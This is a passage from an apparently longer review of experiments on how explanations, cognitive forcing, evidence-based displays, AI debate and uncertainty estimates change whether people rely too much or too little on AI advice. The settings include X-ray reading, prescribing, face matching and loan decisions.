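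Drew Prinster and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation in *Care to Explain?* (2024), an experiment in which 220 radiologists and other physicians read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. A local explanation marked the relevant area of the patient's own X-ray, and a global one showed similar images from past cases. When the advice was right, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. Physicians also spent less time considering the advice with local explanations.

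Some of those X-rays may have been hard to read even without wrong advice, so the low figures do not measure the harm it did. They still make it hard to believe that medical training reliably protects against wrong advice. The explanation that led to faster agreement also led to better decisions when the AI was right, with no clear difference between explanations when it was wrong, so quick agreement is not always a bad sign.

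Physicians who aren't radiologists also read X-rays. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports that physicians did best when the AI's advice came with marks on the image. But all the advice in that experiment was correct, so it could measure the benefit of being persuaded by the AI but not the harm of being persuaded when the AI is wrong.

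### Students who half know the answer

Students fall between novices and experts. They know enough to judge some reasons but are often unsure, so they are a good group for studying both benefit and harm. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 medical students in Wuhan 15 cases each and asked which of five medicines to prescribe. The students spread 100 percentage points across the options, saw GPT-4o's advice and then spread the points again. Half of the students also saw GPT-4o's medical reasoning. GPT-4o was right in 73.4% of cases, while the students had scored 61.7% on similar questions alone.

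In this experiment, "accuracy" means the probability a student assigned to the right medicine. Explanations raised it by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. *AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated and apparently earlier draft, reports a 4.3-point gain and a 4.6-point loss for the same students and the same 3,855 decisions.

| | Draft | 2025 version |
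|---|---|---|
| Effect when the AI was right | +4.3 | +6.3 |
| Effect when the AI was wrong | −4.6 | −4.9 |
| Net effect at 73.4% AI accuracy | +1.9 | +3.3 |
| AI accuracy needed to break even | 52% | 44% |

The draft reports a net effect of 3.2 points, which counts the gains without subtracting the losses. Both versions show the same pattern, but the change between them is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

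Khanna and colleagues also worked out how accurate the students seemed to think the AI was. If *μ* is the accuracy a student attributes to the AI, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other four options, Bayes' rule gives:

odds after the advice = odds before × 4*μ* / (1 − *μ*)

Suppose a student gives one medicine a 30% chance and the AI then recommends it. The AI was 73.4% accurate, so the student should move to about 83%. When the AI was right, students who saw explanations behaved as if it were 88.2% accurate, which would take this student to about 93%. When it was wrong, they behaved as if it were 79.2% accurate. They gave bad advice less weight than good advice, but still too much.

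The paper attributes this excess to explanations, but they raised the implied accuracy by only 4.3 points, so most of the overestimate would apparently have existed without them. Explanations also increased the shift in students' beliefs more after wrong advice than after right advice. This is better evidence against them, because they seem to have made students worse at telling right advice from wrong.

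Showing the AI's uncertainty did not help. Some students saw one recommended medicine, and others saw the AI's top two with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered the first group's performance by 3.1 points and the second group's by 6.6. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a figure like 70% leaves people unsure and that the explanation then resolves their doubt. This is plausible, but the second group also read reasons for two medicines instead of one, so the explanations differed too.

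Competent students who were unsure of themselves gained only 3.6 points from explanations when the AI was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong. Explanations would help them overall only if the AI were right more than about 78% of the time, and it was not that accurate. Less competent students who were sure of themselves gained the most. The analysis was exploratory, but the result makes sense. Competent students often have the right answer already, so they have more to lose, and those who doubt themselves are willing to give that answer up.

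The paper estimates that explaining the AI's advice only to less competent users, or only when the AI is very confident, would achieve 70% to 75% of the ideal benefit, compared with 52% for explaining everything. Nobody in the experiment used either selective rule, so the 70% to 75% range is a projection.

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly reduced the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. After reading misleading explanations, the students were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

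### Which errors persuade an expert?

Xu and colleagues propose that laypeople use an explanation to form an opinion, while physicians use it to check one they already hold. If this is right, expertise should protect people from reasons that clash with what they know, but much less from a wrong answer supported by textbook reasons.

Two earlier results are consistent with this. Familiar-looking features made the employment counsellors in Wan's study more confident, and heatmaps did not help the radiologists in Senoner's study catch errors. In both cases, the explanation highlighted the sort of thing a professional would look at anyway.

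Designers of medical AI often aim for explanations that sound familiar to clinicians. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tested explanations modelled on dermatologists' own reasoning. Among 76 dermatologists, balanced accuracy was 79.9% with plain AI advice and 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013). Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. An earlier study of this kind of system, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations also raised dermatologists' trust and confidence compared with plain AI. Reasons that sound like a colleague's should help when the AI is right, but they could also make its mistakes harder to dismiss.

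Jabbour's result fits this pattern less well. Heatmaps that highlighted irrelevant parts of an X-ray were clearly bad explanations, yet clinicians did not reliably catch them. Perhaps they only glanced at the heatmaps, in which case knowing enough to reject them would not have helped, or perhaps they assumed the AI had seen something they had not.

No experiment described here settles whether expertise protects people or only changes which errors persuade them. An experiment could test this by showing laypeople and physicians the same wrong diagnoses, with a rationale that either contradicts basic medicine or is medically orthodox but does not fit the patient. If expertise only changes which errors persuade people, physicians should reject the first kind of rationale far more often than laypeople do, but accept the second about as often as laypeople do. The existing results weakly suggest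 that expertise does protect people against crude errors, but much less against orthodox ones.

### Anchoring and the order of advice

People who see the AI's answer first may shift their own judgments towards it. This is the anchoring effect that the apartment-price researchers considered. In a 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel stop at either 10 or 65, then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The typical estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65.

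It is much more reasonable to be influenced by an AI's answer, but the answer can act as an anchor in the same way. A physician who sees "melanoma" before looking at a photograph may search it for signs of melanoma, and a narrative that mentions an irregular border points to one. In a human-first order, the physician commits to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This prevents the AI's answer from anchoring the physician's first diagnosis, but that diagnosis can become an anchor too, because people may cling to their own first answer even when the AI is right.

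Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people to a human-first or an AI-first order. The order made no measurable difference to final accuracy, with gaps of 0.5 points for laypeople (p = 0.65) and 2 points for physicians (p = 0.57). However, the researchers classed more people as deferential in the AI-first order. The average increase among laypeople was 8.4 points and was not significant. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, in the group with narratives.

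The researchers call this clear evidence for a human-first order, but that seems too strong. The 153 physicians were divided among eight groups, so 19 points is about four people, and the label has the weakness described above. The two orders also differed in that people in the AI-first groups made their final decision with the AI's answer hidden, while those in the human-first groups could still see it.

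Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) examined the order of advice more closely in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, using an AI that gave no explanations. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, as a border guard does with a passport. The AI was right in 92.5% of cases. Three preregistered experiments, with about 80 people each, compared advice shown with the faces to advice shown later. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly in any of them.

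In the first experiment, people could ask for the AI's verdict and did so for about a quarter of the face pairs. They did slightly worse than usual when the AI was right, because they often went without its help, and somewhat better when it was wrong, although that gain was not significant on its own. In the second, everyone saw the verdict and could ask for a score for how similar the AI rated the faces. People who asked for the score followed the AI less, probably because they already doubted it. The score was the closest thing to an explanation in these experiments, and it did not improve accuracy.

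In the third, people gave their own answer first and saw the AI's verdict only if it differed. The shares reported in the paper give these rates:

| | Advice shown with the faces | Own answer first, advice after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the AI's right answer | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Ended up with the AI's wrong answer | 28% | 38% |
| Final accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that later advice can reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance. That describes the first experiment well, but the final answers in the third showed the opposite pattern. The conclusion holds for the third experiment only if we count just the cases where advice appeared. By design, advice appeared only when people had already disagreed with the AI, so they followed it less, as we would expect.

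In 26% of the pairs that the AI got wrong, people made the same mistake by themselves. In another 12%, they were right at first but changed their minds when the AI contradicted them, which brings the total to 38%. The total was only 28% when the advice appeared with the faces, so there is little evidence here that seeing a wrong verdict first anchored people to it. However, each person saw only three wrong verdicts per condition, and a face-matching verdict without reasons may be a weaker anchor than a paragraph about irregular borders.

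Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice cannot by itself correct the 26%, because the person and the AI have made the same mistake. An explanation might expose the mistake, but a system that shows its advice only after a disagreement would not show the explanation in these cases.

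## Ways of presenting advice that make people think

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice is one form of cognitive forcing, which means making people stop and think. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors work through checklists, take "diagnostic time-outs" or have to rule out an alternative before they settle on a diagnosis. Designers who apply it to AI advice assume that explanations fail mainly because people don't study them. If that is right, people should catch more errors with the same explanation once they have a reason to read it closely. Closer reading won't help, though, when nothing in the explanation could reveal the error.

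### Waiting, asking and answering first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three kinds of cognitive forcing with 199 people. Participants saw photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI correctly identified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing another. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, with the carbohydrate savings and flavour similarity of four replacements.

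In the ordinary versions, the advice and explanation appeared immediately. The first forcing version made people wait 30 seconds, which gave them time to form their own idea. The second showed the advice only to people who clicked a button, on the theory that they would pay more attention to something they had asked for. In the third, people answered alone, then saw the advice and could revise their answer. The researchers hoped that a disagreement would make people curious about the AI's reasons.

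| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled how often people recovered from the AI's errors, although people without AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. The three forcing versions did not differ measurably.

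Overall accuracy rose by only one point, although a 19-point gain on a quarter of the meals would by itself have raised it by almost five. The table doesn't show it, but people must have done worse when the AI was right, finding the main ingredient in roughly 67% of those meals instead of 72%. On these figures, forcing improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. That threshold is rough, because it comes from rounded averages and the overall difference was not significant. But a bank whose model is right 90% of the time can't assume that forcing would improve its officers' decisions.

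The experiment also had no group that faced a forcing step and then saw the AI's answer without an explanation. People who waited 30 seconds may have caught more errors because they looked harder at the photograph, not because of the explanation.

Participants rated the forcing versions as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but the differences in how much they liked and trusted them were small and not significant. The paper is still often cited for finding that people dislike the designs that work best. The stronger evidence for that claim is a correlation: people did better on cases the AI got wrong when they liked and trusted the system less. This could mean that effective designs are unpleasant, or that people who catch an AI making mistakes reasonably think less of it.

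People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*, seemed to benefit more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on this trait. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. For the main ingredient alone, however, the two groups gained almost equally, from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among the others. So the evidence for unequal benefits comes mostly from the harder, two-part answer. Only the high scorers liked the forcing versions significantly less than the ordinary ones.

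Forcing can also direct people's thinking to a particular question. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied 214 people who used AI for writing tasks such as analysing product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before people could review the draft, some had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some had to do both. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the work more mentally demanding. Asking both questions seemed no better and possibly worse. Users nevertheless found the "what if" question more helpful, so a company that relied on its staff's preferences would probably choose the less effective question.

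### Leaving part of the explanation out

A partial explanation gives some of the AI's reasoning and leaves people to work out the rest. For the nurse's loan, the screen might list job history and debt as the most important factors without showing how much each contributed. An officer who wanted to know why the answer was "decline" would have to go back to the file.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two tests of this idea. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. In both, the AI suggested a solution and gave a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People with a high need for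 cognition again gained more from explanations.

The partial explanations did not do better than the full ones, as they should have if people caught errors because they had to fill in the gaps. The result fits better with Vasconcelos and colleagues' finding that people rely less on wrong answers when checking takes less effort. Both tasks suit full explanations, because almost anyone can add up the lengths along a path or recognise a misspelt word once it is pointed out. Leaving out part of an explanation could still work better where the full version mainly persuades, as a fluent rationale for declining a loan might, but these experiments don't test that.

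### Questions in place of statements

An AI can also phrase its explanation as a question. Suppose someone argues that a policy must be harmful because one town that adopted it became poorer. An AI would ordinarily explain that one town is too little evidence, but it could instead ask, "If one town became poorer, does it follow that the policy caused it?" People have to examine the argument themselves to answer.

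In *Don’t Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. People who got questions recognised flawed statements significantly better than people who got ordinary explanations or no feedback. The questions also made people want more information before they made up their minds, according to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, which gives the number of participants as 210.

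The AI in this experiment was always right, so the study shows that questions can help people use good information but doesn't test whether they help people notice bad information. An AI that wrongly classified the nurse's income as unstable might ask, "Can someone who started a job four months ago count on this income?" Some officers would look up the contract, while others would take the question to imply that the answer is no. People who simply became more suspicious of every statement would also score better on flawed ones, so their scores on sound statements matter as much.

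Researchers are now trying to choose such questions more systematically. *Questions* (2025) proposes a classification, based partly on Socratic questioning, for a "reflection machine" that would question decision-makers instead of advising them.

### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that these designs still make the basic mistake of building the explanation around the machine's recommendation. Miller asks readers to imagine two friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. In Miller's view, cognitive forcing is still like Bluster, because it delays the recommendation but still gives and justifies one.

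Miller proposes *evaluative AI*, which would show evidence for and against different options, usually without recommending one. In one of Miller's examples, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The system narrows these to three, and the doctor chooses which to explore. For basal cell carcinoma, it lists the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back as evidence in favour, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can then look at the evidence for and against melanoma.

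A display that doesn't single out one answer should keep people from fixating on one. Miller also argues that it matches the thinking of experts, who quickly form a few hypotheses and then test them. Good experts look for evidence that they are wrong. In a study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, those who settled on an idea early and then tried to disprove it did best. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept every option open did not do much better.

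Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence. Weighing evidence also takes more effort than reading a recommendation, so Miller suggests the approach for important decisions that people make infrequently.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the proposal with 302 people who judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. For each feature *x* and possible price *h*, the system calculated the *weight of evidence*:

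weight of evidence = log [ P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*) ]

If 60% of expensive houses have a fireplace and only 20% of other houses do, the ratio is 3 and its logarithm is positive, so a fireplace is evidence for a high price. A ratio below 1 has a negative logarithm, which means the feature is evidence against a high price.

One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence about it. A second saw only that evidence. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, without a prediction. The researchers chose houses so that the model was right on six and wrong on six.

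| | Prediction with evidence | Evidence about the hidden prediction | Evidence about all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right predictions | 82.2% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
| Agreed with wrong predictions | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Difference | 8.3 points | 4.6 points | 22.3 points |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Time for the whole task | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

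The third row shows how well people told right predictions from wrong ones, which would be the main outcome in the bank's experiment. Showing people evidence about all three prices raised this measure from about 8 points to 22 and took no more time, although people also rejected more right predictions. This is some of the best evidence that changing how advice is presented can improve people's judgment.

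Overreliance fell by 20.6 points, but underreliance rose by 6.6, which limits where the design would help. Even if everyone who rejected a wrong prediction had then chosen the right price, the design would improve accuracy only with a model that is right less than about 76% of the time. Some of them will have chosen the other wrong price, so the real limit is lower.

Gajos and Mamykina found that people learned more from an explanation without a recommendation, but they left open how well this design works when the AI is wrong. It worked badly for the second group in the house-price task. They agreed with fewer wrong predictions, but also with far fewer right ones, apparently because they couldn't tell which price the evidence was about.

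Evidence can also be wrong. In a follow-up where people explained their choices in writing, one expensive house had only positive evidence for "medium" and strong evidence against "high". Everyone who saw the evidence about all three prices chose "medium". They had no AI recommendation to defer to, but the evidence still misled them.

### Tests with less encouraging results

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In this preregistered experiment, 375 participants in Germany estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. To test Miller's proposal, the experiment let one group click to see the evidence for and against an above-median income.

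| | Brier score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation alone | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence alone | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

Evidence on request had the worst average score, not far from the 0.25 that people would get by always answering 50%. However, the differences in score between the groups were not significant, and the scores are noisy because each person had only four cases. People who could request evidence took significantly longer than those given only a recommendation. About 63% of them opened both sides in every round. When they described their reasoning afterwards, they mentioned about half as many of the borrower-style facts, such as age and education, as people without AI did (1.6 against 3.1). Some apparently left part of the thinking to the AI, even though it never gave them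 an answer.

The number of options may explain part of the disagreement between the two experiments. With three prices, people can learn something from evidence about each one that they can't learn from evidence about a single prediction. With only "above" and "below", any evidence for one answer is evidence against the other, so the display is little more than a feature attribution sorted into two columns. If this is right, Miller's approach should help a doctor choosing between several diagnoses more than a loan officer who can only approve or decline.

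*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* reports another two-option test, in which 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. The AI was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between people who got recommendations, people who explored evidence without a recommendation, and people who had no AI. People who explored evidence took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who got only a recommendation.

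Recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people needed before they said a theme was present, and recommendations with explanations lowered it most. Showing evidence without a recommendation did not significantly change this threshold. The paper treats the lower threshold as a hidden bias, which it would be for an investigator deciding whether to accuse someone. But in the puzzles, people without AI were already very reluctant to say a theme was present, so a lower threshold also meant missing fewer real themes. The estimated shifts for a recommendation alone (0.19) and for evidence alone (0.09) are also too close to show convincingly that the two designs differ.

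The kind of evidence people see may matter more than whether a recommendation comes with it. In all three experiments, the evidence came from the AI's own analysis. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people saw the AI's verdict on a claim and its explanation, but could also open the source documents. About two-thirds of participants opened every document. People relied less on the AI when they used the documents, and were more confident in their decisions. Some may have opened the documents because they already doubted the AI. Still, a document can contradict the AI, as the nurse's contract would, which a summary of the AI's own reasons seldom does.

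### Arguments for both answers

Language models can also argue both sides of a question and leave the person to judge. Chenglei Si and colleagues tried this with fact-checking in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024). People who read a single explanation relied too much on it when it was wrong. Showing people arguments for and against the claim reduced this overreliance, but they did not do significantly better than people who used a search engine.

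In a *debate*, two models also respond to each other. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), with questions about a text that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% with no help. Much of that gain could come from learning something about the text. Salman Rahman and colleagues made a fairer comparison, with a single adviser, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). People who read a debate between two AI advisers judged claims about COVID-19 about 10% more accurately than people who heard from one. Debate helped people with mainstream beliefs most, but it also moved some sceptics towards the correct answer.

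These results are encouraging for a design that deliberately exposes people to persuasion for a wrong answer. In Palta's experiment, an argument made wrong answers seem more plausible, which suggests that two sides may be safer than one because each argument weakens the other's effect. But the arguments will only cancel each other out unless people can recognise that the one for the right answer is better. Khan's debaters could quote the text, which gave judges quotations to compare. Two models debating the nurse's loan would have only the file, and neither could mention the contract if it wasn't there.

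*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) suggests combining debate with Miller's proposal. Several models with different sources and styles of reasoning would deliberate about each hypothesis, using formal rules for how arguments support and attack one another. So far this is a research agenda with no experiment.

### Uncertainty in place of reasons

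A simpler design than those above shows people how likely the AI is to be right in the case at hand, so they know when to think harder. On the nurse's application, the screen might show that the model is right on only 60% of applications this close to the cut-off. This wouldn't point the officer to the job change, but it would be a good reason to open the file.

In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2024), Marusich and colleagues found that people made better decisions when they saw the uncertainty of each prediction than when they saw the prediction alone. The benefit held for several ways of displaying the probabilities. In a later experiment, they reused cases from this research and found no gain in accuracy from written explanations. The comparison isn't exact, because the predictions came from different models, but it suggests that a good uncertainty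 estimate can help people more than a written explanation.

However, the probabilities have to be accurate. The researchers had calibrated theirs to match how often the predictions were right. When Cohen and colleagues used probabilities supplied by ChatGPT-5 on LSAT questions, they did not measurably help. In the experiment with meals, Buçinca and colleagues added a confidence message to the ordinary explanation whenever the AI was unsure, and this also made no measurable difference.

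Jessica Bo and colleagues tested warnings for language models in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025). In their experiment, 400 people answered LSAT questions or estimated quantities in pictures, then saw a model's advice and answered again. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice, and others saw highlights on the parts of the answer the model was uncertain about. Marusich and colleagues summarise the results as favouring disclaimers that stay on the screen, while the other methods reduced overreliance but took people longer. Bo and colleagues are less positive, concluding that the warnings reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. This suggests that people also rejected right answers more often. In some conditions people also became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

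A disclaimer that appears with every answer can correct a general tendency to trust the model too much, but it doesn't help people decide which answers to doubt. Highlighting the words the model is uncertain about could help with this, but the highlights may mark uncertainty about phrasing and miss a false fact that the model generated with high confidence.

### What each design costs

The table covers the designs whose effects on reliance are at least partly known. A dash means that none of the results above answers the question.

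| Design, and what it replaced | Overreliance | Underreliance | Time | User approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting, asking or answering first (ordinary explanation) | 64% → 48% | Probably slightly higher | 30 seconds more per case when waiting | Seen as more complex |
| Question about a plan's assumptions (no question) | Lower | – | No extra mental effort | Seen as less helpful than a "what if" question |
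| Partial explanation (no explanation) | Lower, but full explanations did better | – | – | – |
| Questions (statements) | AI never wrong | Lower on flawed statements | – | – |
| Evidence for and against (recommendation) | 74% → 53% with three options | 18% → 24% with three options | From no change to 20 seconds more per case | Popular as an idea |
| Highlighted uncertainty (plain answer) | Lower | Apparently higher | Longer | – |

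Prudence was popular as an idea in an informal survey at one of Miller's talks, where only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. People who have to read the evidence many times a day may feel differently.

In most rows where both kinds of error are known, overreliance fell and underreliance rose. Some of the benefit therefore comes from people becoming more sceptical of the AI in general, which helps only when the AI is wrong fairly often. Showing evidence about several options is the clearest exception, because it reduced agreement with wrong answers three times as much as agreement with right ones. The contrastive explanations that Buçinca and colleagues built from people's likely mistakes improved people's own skills without lowering accuracy during the task.

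### Does the effort last?

People might think harder at first because a design is new, then learn to get around it. For example, an officer can click "approve" at random before the AI's answer appears, or check messages during a 30-second wait. Most of these experiments are too short to rule this out. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes and the word puzzle experiment about 35, and Kornowicz's participants judged only four people.

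Results within the sessions were mixed. In the word puzzles, people who got recommendations needed less evidence in the second half than in the first, while people who explored evidence without a recommendation needed the same amount throughout. This is mildly reassuring for Miller's approach, although the researchers also stopped giving feedback halfway through. But in Kornowicz's experiment, more than a third of the people who could request evidence skipped some of it within four cases, when the novelty should have been greatest.

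Longer studies of such systems exist. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a longitudinal case study in a clinical setting, uses Miller's proposal as its framework. It warns that weighing evidence takes more effort and that decision-makers may prefer simple recommendations. This warning supports the objection, but it concerns what people may prefer and doesn't measure how carefully they still check after six months. To measure how checking changes, a hospital or bank would have to keep some staff on the ordinary screen and compare how many of the AI's errors each group catches in the first week and in later months.

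People may also stop making the effort for a good reason. Suppose an officer handles 40 applications a day with a model that is right on 36 of them, and a 30-second wait on each one has the same effects as forcing did in the meal experiment. The officer would wait 20 minutes a day and catch about 0.8 more of the model's four errors, but lose about 1.8 right answers. An officer who noticed this would have good reason to avoid the wait.

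Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest using forcing only where it is likely to improve the decision. If the model's uncertainty could be used to pick out ten applications that contained three of the four errors, the officer would wait five minutes, catch about 0.6 more errors and lose about 0.35 right answers. Officers would also have more reason to keep taking the wait seriously, because it would signal that something might be wrong. But this works only if the model's uncertainty is higher for answers that are more likely to be wrong, and it would not help the nurse if the model were wrong with high confidence.
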